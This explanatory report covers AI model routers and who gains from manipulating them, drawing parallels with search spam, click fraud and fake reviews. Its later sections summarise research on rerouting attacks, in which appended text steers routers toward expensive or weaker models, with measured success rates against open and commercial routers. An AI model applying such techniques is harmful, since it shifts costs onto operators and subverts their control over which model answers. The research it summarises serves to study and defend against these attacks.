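# Who Gains from Manipulating AI Model Routers, and Which Defences from Search and Advertising Apply

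## What is a model router, and who stands between a user and a model?

A model router is software that decides which AI model, or which company's copy of a model, answers a request. A company's chatbot may pass each question to a router, which picks from a list of large language models (programs trained on text that write replies) that differ in price, speed and ability. OpenRouter (2026), which describes itself as the first and largest marketplace of this kind, offers more than 400 models through one connection. A router is one part of an orchestration layer, the wider system that divides work among models, tools and agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps).

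The router's choice of model determines which company earns the fee, which companies receive the user's text, and sometimes how well guarded the answering model is. Several parties therefore have a reason to distort that choice, including users, the companies that run models, middlemen and the router's operator.

### Why routers exist

Routers exist mainly because of price. Companies charge for models by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses an invented price list set within the range of commercial rates in September 2026. Its most capable tier costs $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, while its cheapest costs $0.20 and $1.20. At those prices, a 600-token query with a 400-token reply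 costs 1.5 cents on the expensive model, 25 times the 0.06 cents it costs on the cheap one. The two models in such a pair are usually called the strong model and the weak model.

Much everyday traffic is easy enough for the weak model, so an application that sends everything to the strong one overpays. If *r* is the strong model's price divided by the weak model's, and *f* is the share of queries sent to the strong model, routing cuts the bill by a factor of *r* / (*fr* + 1 − *f*). With *r* at 25 and *f* at 5%, that factor is 11.4, so a thousand queries cost about $1.32 instead of $15. If someone manipulates the router so that *f* rises to 20%, the same queries cost $3.48.

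These savings are calculated, and Elbakoury and colleagues acknowledge that they shrink easily. Hard queries tend to be long. If the 2% of queries that go to the strong model use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, a predicted 16.9-fold saving falls to about 1.5-fold. A router also has to distinguish easy queries from hard ones individually, and the weak model's average success rate does not help with that. Suppose the weak model is right 90% of the time, the strong one 99%, and the router cannot tell which queries are hard. To reach 98% accuracy, it must send almost 89% of traffic to the strong model, which saves almost nothing.

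### Four separate decisions

"Routing" can refer to any of four decisions. Different parties make them, and different parties gain from bending them.

One is the choice of model. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, describe the standard arrangement for two models. A small classifier reads the query *x* and gives it a score *S*(*x*), an estimate of how complex the query is. The router then applies a threshold *t*:

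- if *S*(*x*) ≥ *t*, use the strong model;
- if *S*(*x*) < *t*, use the weak model.

The operator sets *t* by scoring a sample of normal traffic. To send 5% of queries to the strong model, the operator sets *t* at the score that 95% of the sample falls below. The rule doesn't count queries as they arrive, so the share stays at 5% only while real traffic resembles the sample. The classifier also has to be cheap to run, or it would cancel out the savings, so a small and fairly simple program controls access to a large and expensive model. Shafran and colleagues showed in experiments that altered queries can exploit this.

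A cascade tries the cheapest model first, checks whether the reply is good enough, and moves to the next model up only if it is not. Shafran and colleagues give the example of FrugalGPT, which goes through a list of models in order of price. The decision is based on an actual answer rather than the threshold rule's guess about the question, but each extra model tried adds to the cost of the query.

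Commercial products hide these details behind a few settings. OpenRouter's Auto Router uses another company, NotDiamond, to select the model. The customer can choose a setting from 0 (always the most capable model) to 10 (the cheapest), with 7 as the default, and can restrict the choice to models from particular developers.

Once the model is chosen, a model host runs it. A host is a company that runs models, its own or other developers', and sells access to them. Hosts include developers such as OpenAI, the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and smaller specialists. When a developer publishes a model's files, making it an open-weight model, many hosts can offer it at different prices. By default, OpenRouter strongly favours the cheapest hosts among those without a recent outage.

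Some hosts quantize their copies of a model more heavily than others, storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and OpenRouter acknowledges that these copies can perform worse. Customers can exclude a host, cap the price, refuse hosts that train on customer text, or accept only hosts that retain none of it. All of these settings are off by default.

A safety check can override both choices. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system in ChatGPT that could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a model better suited to handling it with care. The system decides message by message and the switch is temporary, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The decision is based on risk, not price or difficulty. Passing a risky request from a highly capable model to a less capable one is called safety fallback.

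The last decision is which tools or other agents to use. A tool call is a model's instruction to outside software, such as to run a command or fetch a page. A model typically chooses among tools by reading their descriptions, which are usually written by the tools' makers. The wrong tool can expose private data to a stranger or trigger an unwanted action, whereas a poor choice of model mostly leads to a worse or more expensive answer.

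### Automatic choice in ChatGPT

For a while the best-known router was the one inside ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a set of models with a router in front, partly to replace a menu that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users resented the loss of control and some suspected the company of deceiving them. OpenAI brought back an older model for paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing. The Decoder reported that OpenAI withdrew the router some months later for users on its free and $5 plans, and gave them its fastest and cheapest model by default.

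By late November 2026, users were again doing most of the choosing. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on paid plans pick a model and a thinking level, which sets how long the model works before it replies. Free users get one small model, GPT-5.6 Luna. According to the page in October, the "Instant" level on the Plus and Pro plans did not move up automatically for complex requests, and asking for more thought in the message made no difference.

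Some automatic switching remains. A user who reaches a limit may continue on another model. On the $200 plan, for example, someone who uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro drops to GPT-5.6 at medium thinking. The October page stated that ChatGPT could still switch for safety. OpenAI had removed that sentence by late November, which may or may not reflect a change in the product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a setting that lets ChatGPT add reasoning when the user has selected Instant, which can use some of the user's reasoning allowance. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, OpenAI has ended automatic moves to a higher thinking level except where the workspace uses specialised medical routing, though older models may still route requests for safety or for personal finance features.

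So in the largest consumer product, a cleverly worded message now has less influence over which model is chosen than it might have had in August 2025. Automatic model selection matters more where developers buy access to many models at once, and more companies stand between the user and the model there.

### One request, from user to developer

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a refund, and the shop uses a commercial router.

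The customer pays nothing for the reply. They see only their question and the answer, so they have to trust what the shop tells them about which model wrote it.

The shop's application adds its own instructions to the customer's question, and perhaps the customer's order history, before sending it on. The shop pays for the whole request, including the part written by a stranger, and for the reply. Shafran and colleagues base their analysis on this situation, which they note is common to chatbots, coding assistants and writing assistants.

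The router is the next party. OpenRouter charges a percentage on top of the model's price, according to Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026), so its income rises when its customers spend more, although a router known for overspending would presumably lose customers. The text passes through the router's systems, and a router that scores queries has to process their wording. Some firms offer to limit this exposure. The founder of TrustedRouter, a smaller rival, told Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, that its service is encrypted from end to end. A router's operator can tell which host the router picked but does not see what that host runs.

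One or more resellers may stand between the user and the model. A reseller sells access to models it does not run, sometimes without the developer's permission. By that definition, a router that bills for tokens is also a reseller, but the company selling to the user may itself have bought access from a much less visible company. Each reseller takes a margin and can read, store or alter what passes through.

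The host runs the model and collects the per-token price. In an ordinary set-up it processes the text in readable form, and whether it keeps that text depends on its policy and the shop's settings. Only the host knows directly which model file it loaded.

The developer is the last party in the chain. If OpenAI or Anthropic hosts its own model, the same company is both developer and host, and it receives both the text and the money. If another company hosts an open-weight model, the developer never sees the request and may earn nothing from it. To check whether a host offers a faithful copy under the model's name, the developer would have to buy access and test it like any other customer.

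Money and text pass down this chain, and a labelled reply comes back. OpenRouter includes a field in each response that names the model that answered. This field is useful for bookkeeping but weaker as evidence, because each party can only pass on what the party behind it reported. The shop pays for the reply but cannot verify the label by reading it, which leaves room for model substitution, the practice of serving a different or degraded model under the name of the one the customer chose.

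### Control plane integrity

In January 2025 Shafran and colleagues introduced the term *control plane integrity* for the property a router needs if people try to mislead it. They borrow "control plane" from computer networking and use it for any system that orchestrates one or more language models. Such a system has control plane integrity if hostile queries cannot subvert its decisions about which models to call and what to send them.

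The formal version starts from a record of every model call, with the model and the input, which they name the inference flow. The operator's intention becomes a policy: a yes-or-no test on that record. For a two-model router that handles *q* queries, a natural policy is

(number of queries sent to the strong model) / *q* ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the largest share the operator is willing to pay for. An attacker succeeds by producing queries that make the test fail. In the easier version of the problem the attacker may send anything at all. In the harder version the attacker starts from given queries and has to change how the router treats them while keeping the queries, or the replies, close to what they would have been.

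This differs from the more familiar kind of attack on a model, in which someone alters an input to get a wrong or forbidden output. Here, every reply can be correct and harmless even though the operator's spending breaks the policy. Testing each model separately for safety would not reveal the problem, because each model is working properly.

However, the definition covers only attackers who work through queries. A host can game its position in the router's ranking, a reseller can swap one model for another, and a router operator can quietly favour a partner, all without sending a hostile query. In all three cases, the customer loses even if control plane integrity is perfect.

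### The size of the market

OpenRouter had 8 million users in May 2026, according to Bloomberg figures that Mills cites. By 19 August, the company reported over 10 million developers and companies as users and more than 10 trillion tokens a day. At 20 cents per million tokens, the cheapest rate in the price list above, 10 trillion tokens a day would cost $2 million, though the actual total depends on the mix of models used.

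The payments company Stripe (2026) announced on 10 November 2026 that it had completed its purchase of OpenRouter, which by then drew on more than 80 hosts. The two companies had agreed the deal in August without disclosing a price. Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, cites reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) put the price above $7 billion, compared with a reported valuation of $1.3 billion months earlier. Axios reported that Ramp, an expense management company, was developing a rival routing product, and Mills mentions reports of one at Meta called Switchboard.

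Mills also found in August that the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open. OpenAI and Google had one each in the top ten, and Anthropic had none. Since many companies can host the same open model, the choice of host matters for much of this traffic.

Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* describes OpenRouter as the point where customers find, select and use AI services, and where that use is measured and billed. The acquisition gives one company a role in all of those steps. On the day of the agreement, OpenRouter promised to keep treating models equally, without favouring any model, host or parent company, and to route requests only in the user's interest. It did not name an outside auditor to check that it keeps this promise.

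## What do search spam and advertising fraud show about who attacks a ranking?

A router that ranks model hosts does much the same job as a search engine that ranks web pages. In both cases, a program chooses from a long list, and the companies it puts first get the paying customers. Model routers are new, but economists and computer scientists have studied cheating on search engines, advertising networks and review sites for about two decades. They found that the incentive to cheat varies greatly between parties, depending on how much of the gain each can keep and how much each would lose if caught.

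### Search spam as competition for visitors

A page of search results has paid and unpaid links. Advertisers usually pay for each click on the paid links, and the search engine's ranking program chooses the unpaid ones. Search spam means deceiving that program to move a page higher among the unpaid links. There is little room near the top, so the spammer takes visitors from the pages that move down.

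Advertising prices give a rough idea of what those visitors are worth. *Click Fraud*, a 2009 economic study by Wilbur and Zhu, cites an average price of $35 a click for ads on the search "mesothelioma attorney", and as much as $80 in some regions. A single client with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, can be worth a great deal to a law firm. A site that reaches the top of the unpaid results for the same search gets similar visitors without paying per click, so its owner can afford to spend heavily on getting there.

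One hotel chain paid $2.76 per reservation for ads on searches that included a brand name, and $61.71 for ads on general searches. It paid over 20 times as much to win people who had not settled on a hotel, and they are presumably also the people a spammer can most easily divert.

A visit earns nothing until it leads to a sale. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traces how spammers make those sales. It studies email spam but describes the same business model behind manipulated search results, blog spam and some paid advertising. The spammer typically works as an affiliate of an online store and earns a commission of 30–50% on each sale. The store's operators supply the web pages and arrange payment and delivery.

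Between August and October 2010 the team collected nearly a billion links from spam. They visited the sites, grouped them by the goods on sale and the affiliate programme behind them, and placed more than 100 orders. One order, for pills, began with an email from a network of infected computers. The link led to a Russian web address on a machine in Brazil, and the payment page was on a server in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived ten days later from a supplier in India.

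Most links in this chain had many possible suppliers, but banking did not. Levchenko and colleagues found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software advertised in spam. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the three banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, and says spammers rarely changed bank because of the expense. It also warns that closing the banks would not necessarily end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Still, a spammer who can't collect payment gains nothing from a high ranking.

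### Two kinds of click fraud

In most search advertising, the advertiser pays for each click, no matter who makes it. The industry calls clicks and views that do not come from genuine interest "invalid traffic". Wilbur and Zhu divide deliberate click fraud into two main kinds, according to who gains.

Inflationary click fraud benefits the website that displays the ad. Search engines place ads on other companies' sites, known as publishers, and share the fee with them. The publisher typically receives 70%, according to Pearce, Dave and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*. A publisher can therefore raise its income by faking clicks on the ads it carries. In Wilbur and Zhu's model, a publisher that receives *w* per click, with *m* real clicks and *r* fake ones, earns

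*w*(*m* + *r*) − *C*(*r*),

where *C*(*r*) is the cost of the fake clicks. This cost rises ever more steeply with *r*, because a larger number of fake clicks is more likely to attract attention. The publisher keeps adding them until the next one would cost as much as it earns. A higher fee per click therefore leads to more fraud, and a greater risk of detection leads to less.

Competitive click fraud benefits a rival advertiser. Wilbur and Zhu think the rival probably wants the competitor's position. They find the usual explanation, that the rival wants to run up the competitor's costs, unconvincing because faking clicks takes resources and a competitor's loss is not automatically the attacker's gain.

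Their model has two advertisers bidding for one advertising slot. The higher bidder wins, pays the lower bidder's price for each click, and sets a limit on the number of clicks it will pay for. If clicks reach the limit, the winner drops out and the loser takes over the slot at the next-highest bid, which the model sets at zero. The loser can therefore take the slot without paying more per click by using up the winner's budget.

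The winner can defend itself by setting a higher limit. If both advertisers know how many fake clicks publishers will produce, the winner sets a limit high enough to last, and the rival has no reason to attack. Competitive fraud appears in the model only when they are uncertain about that number. The winner then has a reason to keep the limit low, in case publishers produce many fake clicks, but a low limit is easier for a rival to exhaust.

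A 2006 survey of search advertising agencies by the trade magazine *Advertising Age*, which Wilbur and Zhu cite, suggests that both kinds of click fraud occurred in practice. 42% of respondents said they had been victims, and of those, 78% reported the inflationary kind and 53% the competitive kind. These are the agencies' own impressions, and another 38% did not know whether they had been victims.

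### The search engine's own interest

A search engine has a conflict of interest over click fraud, because it earns money from every fake click it fails to detect. In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, argued that advertisers would lower their bids to allow for bad clicks, and spoke of "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". A year earlier, the company's chief financial officer had called click fraud a potential threat to its business model.

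Wilbur and Zhu show that Schmidt would be right if advertisers knew how many clicks were fake. In a made-up example, an advertiser is willing to pay $1 for each of 100 genuine clicks. If publishers add 25 fake clicks, a fifth of the new total is fraudulent. An advertiser who knows this lowers the bid by a fifth, to 80 cents, and pays $100 for the 125 clicks, the same as without the fraud.

This works only if advertisers know how much fraud to expect. When they don't, fraud may lower or raise the search engine's income. If several advertisers value a search about equally, the winner makes little profit and limits its budget for fear of fake clicks, so the search engine's income falls. If one advertiser values the search far more than the others do, it keeps paying, and fraud can shift some of its profit to the search engine. Wilbur and Zhu suggest that the industry might benefit if a neutral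 third party audited the search engines' detection methods.

*An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks* (Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya, 2008) reaches a more favourable conclusion. In its model, better filtering benefits search engines as well as publishers and advertisers, so search engines have a reason to invest in it. Both papers are theoretical, and neither shows whether a router that charges a percentage of spending gains or loses overall when its customers overspend.

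### A click-fraud business in operation

ZeroAccess was a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by a criminal operator. The security company Symantec put its size at 1.9 million computers in August 2013. It made money mainly from click fraud against advertisers. Some of its software opened web pages in a hidden window and clicked on the ads there. Another component redirected the computer's owner to an advertiser's site when they clicked on a search result. These redirects were particularly hard to detect because the visitor was a real person who had just searched for something related.

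On 5 December 2013, Microsoft and Europol tried to stop the fraud by taking down the servers that directed the clicking. Pearce and colleagues used the takedown to measure the fraud, with click records from a large advertising network for the days around it. They looked for sellers of traffic whose clicks collapsed at that moment and whose visitors came from the same parts of the internet as known infected computers. They found 54 such sellers, which together supplied more than 100,000 clicks a day.

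Pearce and colleagues have high confidence in that figure but consider it much too low. To estimate the total, they doubled it to allow for sellers too small, or too mixed with honest traffic, to classify. They then multiplied by five, because only 367 of the 1,766 fraudulent clicks they traced had passed through this network. Their best guess is about a million fake clicks a day, costing advertisers about $100,000 a day at 10 cents each, the low end of the 10–30 cents that advertisers paid.

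They could not tell how much of this money reached the botnet's operators. Publishers can pass ads on to smaller publishers, which can pass them on again, and one path ran through 13 web domains. Each company took a share of the money, so none had much reason to ask where the clicks came from. Some mixed fake clicks with real ones, which made their traffic look more legitimate to the company that passed them the ads. Obscure publishers had little reputation to lose by doing this, unlike well-known ones, and could rejoin elsewhere in the network if expelled.

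The botnet also recovered from the takedown. Its operators had new servers working within hours, then shut down the click fraud the next day and left the words "WHITE FLAG" in their software. They resumed it in March 2014 and were still active that August.

### Fake reviews and what the seller stands to gain

Sellers can also manipulate the information that people and ranking programs use to choose. Two studies of fake reviews show how much the incentive to do so varies among sellers.

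*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of 2,931 American hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked the hotel through it in the previous six months, so faking a review was much cheaper on TripAdvisor. If some types of hotel had more to gain from fake reviews, the gap between their ratings on the two sites should differ from the gap for other hotels.

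The researchers expected small owners to cheat more. A fake review helps one hotel, but if it is discovered, the scandal can damage every hotel under the same owner. In an Irish case they cite, an executive at one hotel solicited positive reviews, and TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the same group. An owner who runs a hotel personally also keeps the extra profit, while an employee of a large company mostly does not.

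The results fit this. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 37 of them with five stars. They also estimate that a hotel near an independent competitor with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

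These numbers come from patterns across reviews, and the researchers did not try to identify any individual review as fake. TripAdvisor's users may have liked independent hotels more than Expedia's did. Such a difference in taste would explain the negative reviews less well, because travellers on one site would have to judge a hotel more harshly according to who owned the hotel next door.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) directly observed Amazon sellers using private Facebook groups to recruit customers, who bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund. For about 15% of products, sellers also offered a payment, averaging about $6. The study found about 23 such groups on a typical day in 2020, averaging 16,000 members each. Research assistants identified roughly 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers between October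 2019 and June 2020.

He and colleagues also worked out when a fake review pays for itself. The refund costs the seller less than it seems, because Amazon passes on most of the purchase price. What the seller really loses is the cost of making the product, plus tax, payment fees and Amazon's commission. If *v* is the profit margin before these charges, as a share of the price, and the commission is 8%, the number of extra sales needed to cover one review is

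(1.175 − *v*) / (*v* − 0.08).

When buyers cannot tell two products apart, the maker of the one that is cheaper to produce, and perhaps worse, has more reason to buy fake reviews. If both sell for $25 and one costs $15 to make, a fake review costs its seller about $19.40 and each genuine sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to recover the cost of the review. If the other costs $20 to make, a fake review costs about $24.40 and each sale earns $3, so its seller needs 8.1 extra sales.

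After sellers began recruiting paid reviewers, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, although some of those sales were to the reviewers themselves. To separate the effect of the reviews from the effects of advertising and price cuts, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions missed most of the benefit, and comparing them with the other products showed that fake reviews increased sales.

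Average ratings fell back within two to four weeks, and sales declined once recruitment stopped. The share of one-star reviews then rose, which suggests that many buyers felt deceived. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, by which time the seller had already made the extra sales.

The rules of each site helped determine who became a target. Sellers on Amazon had little reason to post fake negative reviews of one another's products, because doing so would require buying the competitor's product at full price, and the benefit would be spread across every other seller of similar goods. On TripAdvisor, a negative review cost nothing to post, and the hotel next door would obviously benefit.

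### When an attack pays

None of these researchers states a single rule for all the cases, but their findings fit a simple condition. An attack pays if

*n*(*s*·*g* − *c*) > *F* + *q*·*L*

where

- *n* is the number of attempts;
- *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- *g* is what the attacker gains from each success;
- *c* is the cost of each attempt;
- *F* is the cost of preparation;
- *q* is the chance that someone catches the attacker;
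- *L* is what the attacker then loses.

The left side is the profit from the attempts, and the right side is what the attacker must recover from that profit. The victim's loss is on neither side, so an attack may do enormous damage and still earn the attacker little or not be worth attempting.

Suppose a small publisher rents infected computers to click on the ads on its own site. The numbers are invented. The advertiser pays 20 cents a click and the publisher receives 70% of that, so *g* is 14 cents. The advertising network pays for 60% of the fake clicks and filters out the rest. Each fake click costs the publisher 3 cents, so it makes an average of 0.6 × 14 − 3 = 5.4 cents per attempt, or $2,700 for 50,000 clicks.

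Setting up the site costs $500. There is a 50% chance that the network will expel the publisher and withhold other earnings, a loss of $3,000. The right side is therefore $500 + 0.5 × $3,000 = $2,000, and the fraud makes an expected profit of $700.

| Change to the invented example | Left side | Right side | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,700 | $2,000 | Yes |
| The network pays for only 40% of the fake clicks | $1,300 | $2,000 | No |
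| The network pays for only 20% of the fake clicks | −$100 | $2,000 | No, and more clicks add to the loss |
| The publisher is a large news site with $500,000 to lose | $2,700 | $250,500 | No |
| The publisher infects the computers itself, so that each click costs almost nothing but preparation costs $5,000 | $4,200 | $6,500 | Not at this scale |

The last row shows why a business such as ZeroAccess has to be large. With 100,000 clicks, the left side would be $8,400, and the attack would be profitable if the risk of detection stayed the same. In practice *q* usually rises with *n*, as Wilbur and Zhu assume, so an attacker may do better by spreading the clicks across many small accounts. The condition also applies only to attackers seeking a profit. Someone who wants to harm a competitor, or is just curious, may attack at a loss.

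### The closest parallels in the routing chain

The same condition can help identify which parties in a routing chain have a reason to cheat, but the gains and costs differ. A publisher that fakes a click collects money from an advertiser. A model host that sends itself fake requests through a router pays for them and gets back only what remains after the router's fee, so it would lose money unless the traffic improved its ranking or someone else paid.

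The table matches each kind of fraudster with the party in the most similar position. The matches are based on incentives and are not evidence that any of these parties cheats. One match involves cost shifting, which means making someone else pay for more expensive computation than they meant to buy.

| In search, advertising or reviews | Closest party in routing | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
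| A spammer who pushes a page up the search results to win visitors | A model host that games the router's ranking to win requests | The host must run a model for every request it wins, while an extra visitor costs the spammer almost nothing. The host also earns a fee each time, whether or not the customer is satisfied. |
| An advertiser who clicks on a rival's ads to use up its budget | A user or competitor who sends an application queries that push it to the strong model (cost shifting) | The advertiser takes over the rival's slot. Draining an application's budget does not automatically give the attacker anything, although a user may get a better answer. |
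| A publisher that fakes clicks on the ads it displays | A model host or reseller that increases the number of tokens a customer pays for | The publisher can create clicks at an advertiser's expense. The host or reseller generally needs a real customer's request to inflate. |
| A middleman that mixes fake clicks with real ones | A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model for some requests | A fake click is worthless to the advertiser. A substituted model still produces an answer, which may be good enough that the customer never checks. |
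| A seller that buys fake reviews | A toolmaker or model host that manipulates descriptions, scores or ratings | The reader may be a program rather than a person. A router can also measure price and speed itself, without relying on opinions. |
| A search engine that earns money from fake clicks it fails to detect | A router operator whose income rises with its customers' spending | Advertisers can lower their bids to allow for fraud. A router's customers usually face listed prices, so they have to cut their use or leave. |

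## Who gains when queries are pushed to a more expensive model?

A rerouting attack is an input designed to make a router pick a model it otherwise wouldn't. Usually the attacker wants the strong, expensive model and somebody else pays for it. Shafran and colleagues distinguish two motives. In arbitrage, a user of a flat-price service gets the expensive model for the price of the cheap one. In cost inflation, an outsider aims to raise the operator's bill.

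The operator loses the same amount whether a user or an outsider pushes queries to the more expensive model. The user gets a better answer, or at least hopes to, while the outsider gains only if the operator's loss benefits them, as a rival's loss can benefit an advertiser who clicks on the rival's ads.

### What one user can shift

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant at a flat price. All the prices in this example are invented. The strong model costs the company $0.02 a query and the weak model $0.002, and the router normally sends 20% of queries to the strong model. A user who sends 1,000 queries a day then costs the company

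(200 × $0.02) + (800 × $0.002) = $5.60.

If the user alters the queries so that they all go to the strong model, the cost is $20 a day, and the company pays the extra $14.40.

The user's gain depends on the price of the service. Shafran and colleagues define the value of the arbitrage as *Y* − *X* per query, where *X* is the application's charge per query and *Y* is the cost of buying the strong model directly. If the writing assistant charges 0.8 cents per query, this user pays $8 a day for answers that would cost $20 from a model host, and saves $12. The company normally makes $2.40 a day from this user and now loses $12.

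Few people send 1,000 queries a day. A user who sends 20 a day shifts about 29 cents in daily costs to the company, or $8.64 over 30 days, which a company charging $20 a month could absorb. Arbitrage becomes a serious loss only when many users do it or when a program sends the queries.

At worst, an attack sends every query to the strong model, and the company pays what it would have paid without a router. The possible increase is therefore larger when the router normally saves more. In the example, the bill can rise at most 3.6-fold. If the strong model costs 25 times as much as the weak one and normally receives 5% of queries, the bill can rise up to 11.4-fold.

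A cascade is an exception, because each query that moves up incurs the cost of the weak model's attempt as well as the strong model's. At the same prices, 1,000 queries normally cost $6 in a cascade. If every query moves up, they cost $22, which is $2 more than using the strong model for everything. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), a paper on attacks against cascades, lists such needless escalation among the risks. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents an experimental attack on cascades that handle images. The attack alters images to make the weak model less confident in its answer, so the cascade passes the query to the strong model.

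### The first experiments, in late 2024

Shafran and colleagues tested routers with models that are long out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest. They used a computer search to find short strings of text that raised a router's estimate of a query's difficulty, then added the same string to every query. Telling the router that a question was complex did not work well.

Four of their targets were open routers, which anyone can download. The team set each one to send about half of normal queries to the strong model. With full knowledge of the router, they moved between 73% and 100% of the remaining queries to the strong model, depending on the router and the type of question. The strings were less reliable on routers they weren't made for, where the success rate on multiple-choice questions ranged from 16% to 82%.

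The team could not see inside the commercial routers, so they tried 40 strings made for the open routers, ten per router, on a standard set of 72 open-ended questions.

| Commercial router | Normal share sent to the strong model | Effect of the added text | Bill for 72 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79–91% of the other queries moved up | From $0.13 to about $0.22, or 1.7 times |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15–21% of the other queries moved up, and 1–3% moved down | Not measured |
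| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 of the 40 strings moved every query up, and the rest moved none | From $0.03 to $0.25 with a string that worked, or more than 8 times |

The most striking result, the eightfold rise in the bill at OpenRouter, applies only to the strings that worked. Averaged over all 40 strings, the bill would have risen less than threefold. OpenRouter also had the most room for an increase because it was sending nearly every query to a cheap model.

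NotDiamond already sent 82% of queries to the strong model, which left little room for the attack to raise that share. After allowing for the queries that moved down, the increase was about three percentage points at most. When the team changed the strong model so that the normal share was 54%, the attack still moved up only 13–16% of the queries that normally went to the weaker model. NotDiamond therefore seems to have been harder to fool, as Shafran and colleagues concluded.

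They left out a fourth company, Martian, because its router appeared to ignore the list of models they gave it.

### Route to Rome

Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Rome Attack*, attacked newer routers using less information. They assumed the attacker can see which model the router picks but not how it decides. They observed 120 of the router's decisions before choosing a short piece of text to add to every query. Those 120 queries cost $0.98 on OpenRouter, not counting computing time.

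They tested the text on six sets of questions, including three they had not used to prepare it. The table gives the average share of queries that went to strong models. The last column shows how the change in that share affects cost at the invented prices above, where each percentage point adds 18 cents per 1,000 queries.

| Router | Normal share | Share under attack | Extra cost per 1,000 queries at the invented prices |
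|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, similarity version | 24% | 77% | $9.54 |
| OpenRouter | 27% | 74% | $8.46 |
| RouteLLM, BERT version | 40% | 89% | $8.82 |
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation version | 56% | 95% | $7.02 |
| RouteLLM, language model version | 62% | 81% | $3.42 |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 87% | $4.14 |
| P2L | 67% | 74% | $1.26 |
| RouterDC | 72% | 94% | $3.96 |

Tang and colleagues call the third column the attack's success rate, but it includes queries that would have gone to a strong model anyway. RouterDC's 94% is less impressive given that it normally sends 72% of queries to a strong model. OpenRouter's normal share varied so much between runs that, on three of the six question sets, its standard deviation was larger than its average.

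For comparison, the team added a stock phrase that asks a model to reason in steps. On P2L, the phrase worked as well as the attack, and on OpenRouter it raised the strong models' share from 27% to 42%. People use that phrase simply to get better answers, so a router's operator cannot assume that everyone whose wording raises the bill is trying to raise it.

OpenRouter's billing figures showed the average cost per million tokens rising by a factor of about 2.7 on one question set and 2.9 on another. These figures don't account for the length of the replies. On the second set, replies roughly doubled, from 356 tokens to 740, so if replies make up most of the bill, the cost per question rose about sixfold. On two other sets, replies became shorter, which would have offset part of the price increase.

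Tang and colleagues also tested the router in ChatGPT, which OpenAI has since largely replaced with manual choice. They put 50 questions to GPT-5 in its automatic mode, with and without text they had prepared for OpenRouter. ChatGPT did not reveal which model had answered, so they looked for indirect signs. A language model judging the answers preferred those to the altered questions in 32 of 50 cases (64%). If the text had no effect, a result at least that high would occur about 3% of the time.

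The second sign was the style of the answers, which the team measured with a program trained to recognise wording typical of GPT-5's slower Thinking mode. Its average score was 0.23 for known fast answers and 0.87 for known Thinking answers. The altered questions raised the score for automatic mode from 0.41 to 0.69. If the automatic-mode score is a weighted average of the two known scores, the share of answers from Thinking mode rose from roughly 28% to 72%. This is suggestive evidence at best, because the added text could have changed the style of the answers without changing the mode.

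Tang and colleagues paid for the OpenRouter queries in these tests themselves, and any customer who tricks OpenRouter from their own account raises their own bill. The attack is profitable only inside an application that someone else pays for. Users of such an application often cannot see which model answered, and they don't know the application's settings or list of models. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on information some services do not reveal.

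### Attacks in both directions

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured existing attacks before proposing a detector for them. It used the four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. Both models were old when the paper appeared in January 2026, so the results are better evidence about the routers than about current prices or answers.

Researchers tested "cost escalation", which pushes easy queries to the strong model, and "quality hijacking", which pushes hard queries to the weak one. Each router initially split queries evenly between the two models. On school maths problems, an attacker who could read the router's scores moved 86–99% of the weak model's queries to the strong model. An attacker with no access to the router moved 41–90% by using a language model to write text resembling difficult questions.

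Zhang and colleagues point out that a completely successful attack, which sends every query to the strong model, doubles the cost. That figure depends on their test setup, in which half of the queries already went to the strong model and the weak model was counted as free because they ran it on their own computers. On the same accounting, the bill for a router that normally sent 5% of queries to the strong model would rise 20-fold.

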